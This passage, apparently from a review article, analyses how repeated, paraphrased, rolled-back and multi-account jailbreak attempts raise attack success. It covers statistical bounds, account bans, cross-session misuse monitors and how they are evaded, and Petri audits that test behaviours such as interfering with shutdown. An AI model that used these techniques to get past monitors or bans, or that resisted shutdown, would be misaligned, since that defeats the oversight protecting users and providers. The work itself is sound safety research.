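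The method works only if the copy misbehaves in the same ways as the original. If the copy tends to produce answers that the original would almost never produce, nearly all the weights are tiny, and the estimate stays too low until a rare response with a huge weight is sampled. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They test combinations of these settings on a tenth of the requests and use the best combination for all the requests.

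With 1,000 responses per request, most of their estimates agreed closely with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also needed fewer samples to measure how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, and the reduction was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

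However, the comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary responses were harmful, and those are where importance sampling would be most useful. Some estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on closed models.

### The same request in other words

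Angell and colleagues then used another model, Grok 3, to paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the requests more effective. The estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the most effective paraphrase.

The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, so the researchers checked some of the paraphrases with ordinary sampling. Out of 100 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 11 produced at least one harmful response in 100 attempts with the original wording, and 61 did with the paraphrase that had the highest estimate. The figures were 17 and 64 for Qwen, and 5 and 31 for Phi-4. So even 10,000 attempts with one wording and no harmful response are weak evidence about how a model will respond to the same request worded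 differently.

This makes it important to test a range of wordings. If F is the share of tested wordings with a success probability of at most τ, the chance that n new wordings include at least one above τ is 1 − F^n. For example, if 1% of wordings work more than a tenth of the time, 100 new wordings have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the results for the other 70% quite accurately.

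That was an easy test, because they split the paraphrases at random. Nearly every request would have had wordings in both groups, so the predictions concerned new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also gives a zero chance of exceeding the highest probability already measured. Jones and colleagues' straight-line extrapolation avoids that limit, and Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure each message and the extrapolation to forecast further.

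### Guaranteed bounds from the tree of possible responses

Any estimate from sampling can be wrong through bad luck. Nazeri and colleagues developed a method for computing a lower bound that is certain. It treats a response as a path through a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance that the model writes that response.

Suppose the crossword assistant begins with a refusal 90% of the time, with "Well" 8% of the time, and with something else 2% of the time. After "Well", it reveals the answer in a quarter of cases and gives a hint in the rest. Following only the "Well" branch is enough to establish that the assistant reveals the answer at least 2% of the time, whatever the other branches contain.

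The full tree is far too large to search, so Nazeri and colleagues follow branches that are probable and that produce internal activity in the model similar to that of known harmful responses. Once the judge flags a partial response, they add the whole branch's probability to the bound and stop following it. A poor choice of branches makes the bound less useful but never wrong, because the bound counts only probability that the search has found.

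Seven tests of the method used six prompts and three open models. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling from Phi-4 produced only about a dozen responses to one prompt, all harmless, which left an interval of 0% to 26% for the probability of a harmful response. At the same temperature, 1.0, the tree search proved that this probability was at least 2 in 100 trillion. The highest lower bound in any test was 1.3 in a million.

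These bounds can be far below the true value. For one prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, 8.6% of sampled responses were harmful, with an interval from 2.4% to 21%, but the lower bound from the tree search was only 4 in a billion. The gap arises because a language model can word the same answer in a huge number of ways, and a short search can add up the probabilities of only a few. If each token in a 128-token response has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 700,000.

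The bound proves that a harmful response is possible, and the search provides an example that a developer can use in training. But the guarantee depends on how accurately the judge identifies harmful responses. In most of these tests the judge was a list of forbidden words, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would count as harmful.

A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe, as a later revision of *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out. The BEAVER method gives both a lower and an upper bound. In the crossword example, if the search has also confirmed that every possible refusal is harmless, only 2% of the probability remains unexplored, so the chance of a revealed answer is between 2% and 4%.

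BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished response. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order could resolve every response above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model. They tested BEAVER on leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text, using five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. With it, they proved that up to 7.6 times as many prompts were risky as they could with a sampling-based method that has a comparable guarantee, and they ran the model fewer times. From a random sample of adversarial prompts, they also concluded with 95% confidence that, for every model and task, at least 42% of such prompts were risky.

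A proven upper bound on a message's chance of success would be valuable against an attacker who resends that message. If the chance is at most one in a million, the chance that at least one of 1,000 repeats succeeds is at most 0.1%. But the proof covers only that exact message, and Angell and colleagues' paraphrases show that it might be of little use for a slightly different one.

### A certificate for a whole conversation

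Small risks add up over a conversation. If each turn has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before, then the chance that all 20 turns of a conversation are safe is at least 0.99^20, or about 82%. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, also shows that if each turn has at least a 1% chance of going wrong when no earlier turn has, then the chance that at least one of the 20 goes wrong is at least 18%.

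Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, tried to improve on the plain product. They sort dialogue states into clusters of similar conversations and estimate the safety of two kinds of turn separately: those that stay within a cluster and those that move to another. Suppose turns within a cluster are safe 99.9% of the time and moves between clusters 99% of the time. A 20-turn conversation with three moves is then safe with probability of at least

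0.999^17 × 0.99^3 = 95%

instead of 82%. The attacker may choose when to change the subject, though, so the calculation has to use the worst path available. If the attacker can move to a new cluster at every turn, the guarantee is back to 82%.

Liu and colleagues' example is inconsistent. It assumes the worst possible turn is safe 90% of the time but moves between clusters are safe only 70% of the time. By their definitions, the 90% figure already covers these moves, so the two figures can't both be right.

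The paper's other main idea, safety persistence, has a similar problem. It requires that, from any safe state and against any permitted attacker, the next state has a probability of at least β of being safe and keeping a set share of the current state's distance from the unsafe region. This guarantees safety over k turns with probability β^k, which Liu and colleagues say improves on the plain product when β is higher than the worst turn's probability of being safe. But β cannot be higher, because any turn that meets the condition is safe. For Llama 2, they estimated β at 79% and the worst turn's probability of being safe at 78%, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

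They calculated certificates for six models and ran 100 test conversations for each setting. The table shows three of the models.

| Target | Turns | Plain product | Certificate | Conversations that stayed safe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 20% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 42% | 51% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 18% | 28% | 58% |
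| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 29% | 36% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 1% | 2% | 22% |

Even the best of these models is far below 99% per turn. GPT-4o's per-turn rates multiply to 44% over five turns, which implies about 85% for the worst turn.

The certificates are also less certain than they sound. The theory requires knowing how safe the model is against the worst message an attacker could send, but the experiments estimate safety within a cluster from the average over 100 randomly altered messages. An attacker who chooses the alteration can do better than average. A hundred samples are also too few. Even if all 100 responses were safe, the bound from the start of this section would support only 97% safety per turn, or 55% over 20 turns. Supporting 99% per turn takes at least 299 samples, all of them safe.

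### Which attacks the certificate covers

The certificate covers only small character edits. In the main tests, the attacker may change up to five characters of a reference message at each turn. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover rewording the message or steering the conversation towards a harmful subject.

They did test a form of Crescendo, and every model stayed safe at a rate above its certified figure. But their version followed prepared templates instead of adapting to the target's replies. In *MT-JailBench*, an adaptive Crescendo with ten messages succeeded on 67% of requests to GPT-4o even under the strictest count, leaving 33% safe, compared with the 55% certified for five turns. The two tests used different requests and judges, and the adaptive attack could retry failed turns, so this doesn't contradict the certificate, but it does show that a developer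 shouldn't expect the certified figure to hold against a real multi-turn attack.

The certificate also covers only a single conversation. Liu and colleagues do not consider attackers who restart or use rollback, but the plain product of per-message probabilities extends to both if the service carries nothing over between conversations. If every message an attacker could send from a safe state has at least a 99% chance of a safe response, the probability that all B responses are safe is at least 0.99^B, however the attacker divides the messages between continuations, restarts and rollbacks. The guarantee is 82% for one conversation of 20 turns, but 13% for ten such conversations, which use 200 messages. GPT-4o's certificate of 55% for five turns falls to 17% over three conversations.

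To have a 90% chance of handling 1,000 messages without a failure, a model would need a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 9,500 per message. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 28,400 test messages with no failures, and the result would apply to an attack only if the test messages were as likely to cause a failure as the ones an attacker would choose.

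## Monitoring across sessions: whether a deployed service allows the repeats

ASR@N is a realistic measure of risk only if an attacker can keep trying after each failure. This is possible in most research tests, where a script sends the next attempt as soon as the last one fails. A company that runs a model for the public can limit how many messages each user sends, ban accounts, or notice that fifty conversations resemble each other. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts may then get only 20, and an ASR@1000 measured in a laboratory would overstate the risk.

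Some developers rely on limiting repeated attempts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, describes refusals, blocks and bans as the company's way of slowing people who probe for dangerous biological knowledge. OpenAI worries less about a single harmful response because it expects an attacker to need repeated help over many steps.

### How blocking caps the success rate

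Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and that after each failure the provider bans the attacker's account with probability q. Let S be the chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails and the account survives, the attacker is back in the starting position, so

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q) · S

Solving for S gives

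S = p / (p + q(1 − p))

This is the cap for an attacker who never stops trying. An attacker who stops after N attempts succeeds with probability S · {1 − [(1 − p)(1 − q)]^N}. The table shows the results for p = 1%.

| Attempts planned | No bans | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | 50% | 17% | 4.8% |

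If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned (q = 5%), planning 1,000 attempts is no better for the attacker than planning 100, because the account rarely lasts past 100. If the provider instead always bans an account at its 20th failure, the attacker's chance of success is similar, at 18%.

Bans protect difficult requests most. In the earlier invented list, where half the requests succeed 10% of the time, a quarter succeed 1% of the time, and so on, 10,000 attempts succeeded on 92% of requests. With q at 5%, that falls to 39% no matter how many attempts the attacker plans, even with a new account for each request. It would be lower with one account for the whole list, since a ban over one request would also stop attempts at the others.

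With a rate limit of 100 attempts a day, 10,000 attempts take 100 days. The delay alone doesn't reduce the attacker's chance of success, but it gives the provider time to notice the attempts and fix the weakness.

Providers can't simply make q very high, because their classifiers also flag innocent users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and one flag is enough for a ban, a user who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63% chance of being banned. Waiting for several flags protects such users but gives attackers more attempts.

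An attacker can also open another account. In the example with p = 1% and q = 5%, an attacker loses about five accounts to bans per success, on average, and 17 accounts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A ban is therefore a hard limit on N only for someone who can't return. How much it hinders everyone else depends on how hard it is to get a new account. Identity checks make that harder, and Anthropic began requiring them from some users in April 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

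### What providers publish about bans

Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Its two previous reports gave 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 and 690,000 for the first half. Enforcement is common, but we can't estimate q from these totals. They cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and they don't show how many harmful attempts an account made before its ban. The increase could reflect more users, better detection or more fake accounts.

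Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 11% of the number of appeals. That percentage is a poor guide to how many bans were mistakes, because there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page lists warnings, restricted access and terminated access as possible penalties, and OpenAI says it considers repeat violations when choosing one. The page gives no totals. For Astra, OpenAI may respond to a risky account with extra monitoring, stricter blocking or a ban.

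Many people also reach a model through another company's app, where thousands of users may share one developer account. OpenAI lets the app attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. The identifier doesn't carry over between sessions automatically, so the app has to send the same code each time. OpenAI therefore depends partly on the app's developer to count one person's attempts accurately.

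### A monitor with a memory

Counting attempts per account is not enough if the attacker has several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that collects evidence across accounts while the conversations are still going on. It handles each new message in four steps:

1. A language model reads the current conversation and scores how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1.
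2. The system converts the conversation into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds the conversation to the cluster of earlier ones with the most similar meaning, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, and the system adds up their highest scores.
4. If that total passes a threshold, or the new conversation is suspicious enough on its own, a second language model reads it together with the most suspicious earlier ones. This model decides whether to refuse the message.

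Suppose the system reviews a single conversation only if it scores above 0.8, and a cluster of related conversations only if its top five scores add up to more than 1.5. It would not review five related conversations individually if each scored 0.4, but it would review them as a cluster because their scores total 2.0. The system compares new messages with a summary of each cluster instead of every past conversation, so it adds almost no delay for about 99% of messages.

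Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on hacking exercises that an attacking system had divided among AI agents in separate accounts. They mixed the resulting conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, mostly from coding agents. They compared the monitor with a standard one that used the same language model but read one conversation at a time. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's harmful messages.

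| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | With memory | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | With memory | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Memory helped at both traffic levels. To catch 85% of attacks in the heavier traffic, the standard monitor had to interrupt twice as many harmless conversations as the monitor with memory. The monitor with memory also caught attacks earlier. Among the slowest detections, attackers took about 25 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37 under the standard monitor, although the two monitors may have been set to different false-alarm rates.

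The false alarms are still a serious problem. One of the test streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse about 400 harmless conversations, so most of its refusals would be mistakes even if it caught every harmful one. If only one conversation in a million were harmful, it would refuse about 14,700 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A provider could use the monitor's flags to refuse a message or order a closer look, but not to ban accounts automatically.

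The 85% also does not cap the attacker's success, because one refusal counts as a catch even though the attacker may have other accounts still active. For detection to limit N, the provider would also have to block the related accounts, which Brown and colleagues did not test.

### Repeated attempts leave evidence

Those tests used attacks that split one task into parts rather than repeating the same request. Better evidence about repetition comes from a two-month exercise in which six red-teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs and 2,985 sessions (separate conversations).

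The monitor flagged harmful messages more often as related activity built up in other sessions, both for divided tasks and for ordinary jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues hadn't designed the monitor for ordinary jailbreaks, and they attribute the result to attackers reusing variants of the same attack, even after switching user IDs. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

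Some of the increase across sessions could have other causes. The monitor improved during the exercise, for example, and the people with the most related activity may have used more obvious attacks. But the explanation is plausible, and it fits the advice in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) to treat many near-copies of refused messages as a strong sign of repeated jailbreak attempts.

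If repetition makes detection more likely, q rises with each failure, and the cap on the attacker's overall chance of success falls quickly. With p at 1% and q fixed at 1%, the attacker eventually succeeds half the time. If q instead starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the attacker succeeds 11% of the time.

Some monitors that track users across sessions ignore repetition. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes one that keeps a checklist for each user of the components of a harmful project that the model has already supplied. In a test on 336 scenarios, the checklist found 75.0% of attacks, while a detector that judged sessions separately found 44.6%. Duplicates add nothing to the checklist, which helps it ignore noise, but a hundred failed attempts at one request also go unrecorded. A provider worried about many repeated attempts needs to record failures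 as well as what the user obtained.

### Where the protection ends

Magnet links sessions by user ID, and Isak and Dressman acknowledge that it assumes one account per attacker. They suggest that future systems link accounts by payment method or device. Brown and colleagues' monitor doesn't need a shared ID, but its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and they say it doesn't solve distributed misuse. Their simulated streams are also weak evidence about attempts spread over months, because a real service has to decide how long to keep old conversations and how much weight to give them.

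Monitoring across sessions can't prevent repeated attacks on a model whose weights anyone can download. Someone running the model themselves has no provider to limit their request rate or ban their account, and they can save and restore any dialogue state exactly. For the open Llama and Qwen models in the earlier experiments, ASR@N therefore doesn't need to be adjusted down for blocking. If anything, it understates the risk, because someone with the weights can weaken the model's refusals directly, as Angell and colleagues did, and may not need repeated attempts.

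### Checkpoints in agent products

Rollback is harder for a provider to treat as suspicious, because ordinary users also do it to recover from errors or compare approaches. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists several products that let an operator return an agent to an earlier checkpoint and try again, including Claude Code, Cursor, LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit.

Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent but not the outside world. If an agent pays a bill and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, it has no record of the payment. It may pay again with a new reference number, so the bank treats this as a separate payment. This happened in all ten of Zheng and colleagues' trials with a simulated bank, and in none of ten trials without a restore.

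Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, ACRFence, that keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new action with the log. If the action is essentially the same as one already taken, the system returns the recorded result instead of repeating the action. If it differs, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch. They had not yet built or tested ACRFence, and the model that compares actions could make mistakes.

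The same principle would help against branching attacks. Rollback helps an attacker partly by removing a refusal from the target's conversation history. If the provider keeps its count of refusals outside the conversation, refusals on abandoned branches still bring the attacker closer to a ban. Users who restore checkpoints for ordinary reasons would rarely add to the count.

Monitoring across sessions requires the provider to know which messages belong together. OpenAI says that one of Astra's monitors, which looks for agents exceeding their instructions, can't connect some developer requests into a full history because they carry no lasting conversation identifier. Although that monitor isn't meant to catch jailbreaks, the same problem would affect a count of refusals per conversation, but not a count per account.

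### What a test has to state

Bans are awkward to include in a red-team test. If the provider suspends a tester's account after 30 of 100 planned attempts, the other 70 never happen, and recording them as failures would make the target look safer than it is. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest measuring the effect of bans separately. In the main test, the developer leaves accounts open but tells red-teamers whenever they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which sets the size of the penalty. If getting a new account takes three hours, the five bans per success in the earlier example add about 15 hours to the time each success takes.

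This keeps the red-teamers searching for weaknesses while giving them a reason to avoid bans. It also lets the developer update the penalty when identity checks change, without repeating the main test. The method applies only to models that people use through a provider.

Without such details, a reader can't interpret a success rate. The following figures all describe the same target and request, with a 1% chance of success per attempt:

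| Repeats and safeguards assumed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 1% |
| 100 attempts, no bans | 63% |
| One account, 5% chance of a ban after each failure | 17% |
| Ten such accounts, which the provider doesn't link | 84% |
| Downloaded weights, 1,000 attempts | above 99.9% |

A test report should therefore state how many attempts were allowed, whether the attacker could restart, roll back or change accounts, and which filters, rate limits, bans and monitors were on. OpenAI, for example, tested Astra against jailbreaks with and without its production safeguards, but reported success by number of attempts only for tests run without them. Results without safeguards measure the model's own resistance. Estimating the risk from the public service also requires a measured value of q and the cost of a new account.

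## Petri and published safety tests: which attempts and branches get reported

An attacker who rolls a conversation back leaves several versions of it, and a tester who wants one result has to pick a version or combine them. This problem arises in Petri, the auditing tool that Jao and Lampinen compared with a branching search. AI companies use Petri to check models before release and publish findings from it in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

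### How a Petri audit works

In a Petri audit, one model (the auditor) tests another (the target), and a third (the judge) scores the result. The tester gives the auditor a seed instruction, which is a short description of what to investigate, such as whether the target would interfere with its own shutdown. The auditor then invents a scenario by writing the target's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), playing the user, and making up the results when the target uses tools. If the target opens a file, for example, the auditor writes the file's contents.

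After a disappointing reply, Petri's auditor can roll back and try something else, or restart with a new system prompt. The judge therefore receives a transcript that may contain several branches, with instructions to score them as a whole. The judge rates about forty aspects of the audit from 1 to 10, including how concerning the target's behaviour was overall.

Scoring all branches together makes sense for some measures, such as whether the target recognized that it was being tested. The judge counts a remark to that effect in any branch, even if the auditor later deleted it. The target may also have recognized the test in other branches without mentioning it.

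### Why one study removed rollback

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) aims to make audits harder to distinguish from real use, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In earlier work that the paper cites, some target models said they suspected a test in 17% to 21% of audits.

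Their main measure is the realism win rate. They show a copy of the target two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the audit wins, so 50% would mean the model could not tell audits from real use.

This comparison needs a single conversation, because a transcript that returns to the fourth turn three times would look artificial however realistic each branch was. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore removed the auditor's rollback and restart tools, which left one branch of up to 30 turns and no need to choose which branch to score. They were also more confident in the judge's other scores when these applied to one branch.

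The change made the tests narrower. Petri 2.0 came with 181 seed instructions, and Ahlqvist and colleagues dropped 32, including six (only 3% of the total) because they needed several branches. A single conversation can't properly test the behaviours these six covered. One had the auditor split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions and ask each in a fresh conversation, so that the target never saw the pattern. Two checked whether the target's answers changed with the year in its system prompt. Another two tested whether the target could interpret a message it had written to itself in an earlier conversation, and the last let the target rewrite its own system prompt over many rounds.

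Ahlqvist and colleagues also reworded some of the instructions they kept. One had told the auditor to "use retry liberally" when the target declined, and the new version told it to "be persistent". This changes the attack, because a persistent auditor leaves the refusal in the conversation, and leaving it there made attacks less successful in *Reject, Remember, Retry*. The single-branch audits may therefore underestimate what a determined attacker could get from the same target.

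### What a wider search found

For comparison, Ahlqvist and colleagues restored the auditor's rollback tool, raised the limit to 235 turns and stopped the auditor from finishing early. They ran this setup with 50 seed instructions. The median audit had eight branches for Claude Sonnet 4.6, nine for Claude Opus 4.8 and five for GPT-5.5. Two judge models scored each branch separately.

The alternative, called critique refinement, used a similar amount of compute to make a single conversation more realistic. The auditor drafts four versions of its next action, a copy of the target criticizes each one, and the auditor revises them. After two rounds, the copy picks the most realistic version, and only that one reaches the target.

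The wider search found more bad behaviour than the ordinary audits. On a scale from 0 to 1, its most concerning branch averaged 0.36 for Sonnet, compared with 0.23 for an ordinary single-branch audit. The averages were 0.28 and 0.13 for Opus, and 0.37 and 0.25 for GPT-5.5. These figures exclude branches that strayed from the seed instruction. Critique refinement scored 0.35 on Sonnet with one branch, so the wider search had almost no advantage over it there.

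Critique refinement was better at producing realistic conversations. The table shows realism win rates, including two ways of scoring the most realistic branch from the wider search.

| Conversation scored | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single-branch audit | 8.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Most realistic branch, scored on the comparisons used to pick it | 25.8% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
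| Most realistic branch, scored on different comparisons | 17.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Critique refinement | 27.8% | 5.9% | 5.5% |

The difference between the second and third rows comes from selection bias. Each branch took part in 20 comparisons. Some branches won extra comparisons by chance, and picking the branch with the most wins favours those branches. Ahlqvist and colleagues corrected for this by picking the branch on half of the comparisons and scoring it on the other half. For Opus, the apparent improvement over an ordinary audit disappeared.

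The same bias probably affects the scores for the most concerning branch, because Ahlqvist and colleagues used the same judge scores to pick that branch and report how bad it was. Suppose four branches all deserve a score of 0.23 and the judges' random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the four measured scores would average 0.33, although no branch is worse than the others. The actual size of the judges' errors on this measure is unknown. When a person rated whether targets had noticed the test, the judges' average differed from the human rating by 1.45 points on the ten-point scale, or 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those transcripts were unusually difficult, but random error could still account for much of the increase.

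The study already had two judges, so a remedy would take little extra work. One judge could pick the worst branch and the other could score it. Errors that both judges make would remain, so a person should still read the branches that matter most.

### The worst branch, all of them or a random one

If a judge scores one of an audit's eight branches 0.9 and the other seven 0.1, reporting the worst branch gives 0.9 and reporting the average gives 0.2. Reporting a randomly chosen branch also gives 0.2 on average, but any single draw is either 0.1 or 0.9.

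The worst branch is the best guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve, for the same reason as ASR@N, but it likewise depends on the number of attempts. If each branch has an independent 10% chance of serious misbehaviour, an audit with five branches has about a 41% chance of finding at least one case, and an audit with nine has about a 61% chance. The median number of branches was five for GPT-5.5 and nine for Opus 4.8, so comparing their worst branches would make Opus look less safe even if the two models behaved identically. A fair comparison needs the same number of branches for each model.

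An average or a random draw avoids that problem but includes branches that have little to do with the test. Judges rated how well each branch followed its seed instruction, again from 0 to 1. First branches averaged 0.85 to 0.88, depending on the target, but branches from the fourth on averaged about 0.43 to 0.52. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that the auditor starts to vary its approach once it treats the audit as complete, and that later branches often contain only part of an audit. Averaging also counts a shared opening once for every branch that grew from it, so an opening with many branches can dominate the result.

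The first branch is the closest match to a single run, because the auditor hasn't yet reacted to any failed branch. But with 235 turns available, the auditor made its first branches 3.5 to 6 times longer than single-branch audits.

Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend the wider search for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, since current models rarely seem to game these tests, and realistic single conversations if gaming is the main worry. That advice is reasonable for Petri, where the auditor invents everything, but a tester can avoid the conflict between realism and branching by starting from a real conversation. They describe an OpenAI method called deployment simulation, in which real conversations are stripped of identifying details and cut off partway, and a new model writes the next response. The new model showed signs of noticing a test about as often as in ordinary use. OpenAI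 has used the method in its GPT-5.6 system card to forecast changes in disallowed content. In principle, a tester could draw many responses from each cut-off conversation. The approach is less suited to attacks that have not happened yet, because there are no conversations to start from.

### Keeping the search out of the transcript

A tester can also allow rollback and still produce clean transcripts. To train a monitor that reads an AI agent's internal activity, Alfano, Stein and colleagues needed realistic examples of people misusing the agent for hacking (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). Their red-teamer, also an agent, can send messages, return to an earlier checkpoint, restart the target and, where the test permits, change the output of the target's tools.

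The red-teamer keeps its own record of the search, including the branches it abandoned, which gives it the memory that made rollback effective in *Reject, Remember, Retry*. The target receives only the current branch. Each saved transcript follows one conversation from start to finish, so a judge doesn't have to read several versions of it.

A model then divides each transcript into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labels each one harmful or harmless, or leaves it unlabelled if the answer is unclear. If the target refuses a harmful request, the request and the refusal get different labels, so the training data doesn't depend on one verdict for the whole conversation. A tester who wants a success rate still has to decide which of the saved conversations to count.

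Alfano and colleagues compared their red-teamer with PAIR, the attack that rewrites its message after each reply, on the same 100 hacking objectives. The target was Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI, with a fixed set of defences.

| Attacker | Queries per objective to succeed on half of them | Success after 256 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming agent | 30 | 84% |
| PAIR | 131 | 54% |

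The two attackers had the same query limit, so the agent's lead doesn't come from sending more messages. PAIR gained only four points between 131 and 256 queries, so more queries would probably not have helped it much. The agent gained 34 points between 30 and 256 queries. A developer who tested Beam with PAIR alone might have concluded that nearly half of the objectives could not be achieved.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rollback, because the agent also had a catalogue of attack tactics and a wider choice of actions, either of which could explain part of its lead.

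Dou and Yang divide the work in a similar way in AJAR, which they built on Petri. One program proposes attack messages and scores the replies, while an auditor agent controls what the target sees. The auditor can keep a failed message as a private draft, leave it in the conversation, or remove it by rolling the conversation back. They argue that ordinary attack programs store their best message, but the target has already seen all the bad ones.

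The benefit of rollback was greatest where refusals were common. AJAR's version of X-Teaming succeeded on about three quarters of the cybercrime and chemical or biological harm requests that the original version had failed on. For misinformation, the original version did better overall, at 85.3% compared with 76.5%. Dou and Yang suggest that rollback matters most when an early refusal makes the target more resistant, which agrees with the simple model of rollback and restarts.

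AJAR also shows why turn count is a poor measure of effort. Its successful Crescendo attacks took 3.42 turns on average, compared with 3.80 for PyRIT. But the rules allowed seven turns with three retries per turn, so an attacker could send up to 28 messages in what would still appear as a seven-turn conversation.

### What system cards disclose about repeated attempts

Some developers publish results for more than one attempt. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, includes such figures for prompt injection attacks on agents.

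| Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

If every scenario on the graphical interface had the same 17.8% chance of success per attempt, the success rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts. It was still below 79% after 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others.

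The two rates after 200 attempts exactly match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the safeguards protected three of them, a difference that chance could easily produce. Publishing the number of scenarios next to the percentages would prevent readers from overinterpreting the difference.

A success rate can also be ambiguous even when the number of attempts is known. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's review of the Claude Fable 5 system card, gives success rates for adaptive attacks on coding agents of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If these are shares of scenarios, both models withstood all 200 attempts in almost every scenario. If they are shares of individual attempts, as many as 56% of scenarios could have failed at least once for Fable 5, and over 98% for Opus 4.8. These maximums assume that every scenario was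 equally difficult, which is unlikely, but the range is still too wide to tell from the percentage alone how safe either model is against a persistent attacker.

The same difficulty arises with refusal rates. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request went to Astra once, the 8.5% that got through is an ASR@1, and ASR@10 could be anything from 8.5% to 59%. Astra's system card does give results by number of attempts, but for other jailbreak tests.

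Google also allowed many attempts in the Gemini 3.8 Flash tests that Damianakis and Psounis cite. Its results can't be ranked against Anthropic's because the scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts all differ. Results on a shared benchmark are easier to compare. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. A buyer can learn from such a result which model did best, but not how many more attempts an attacker would need.

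### Attackers that adapt

The number of attempts matters less if the attacker can't learn from them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues generally for testing defences against attackers who adapt to them. An Anthropic system card covers adaptive attackers separately, alongside sections on single-turn requests, multi-turn conversations and a live bug bounty, in which outsiders earn money for finding weaknesses.

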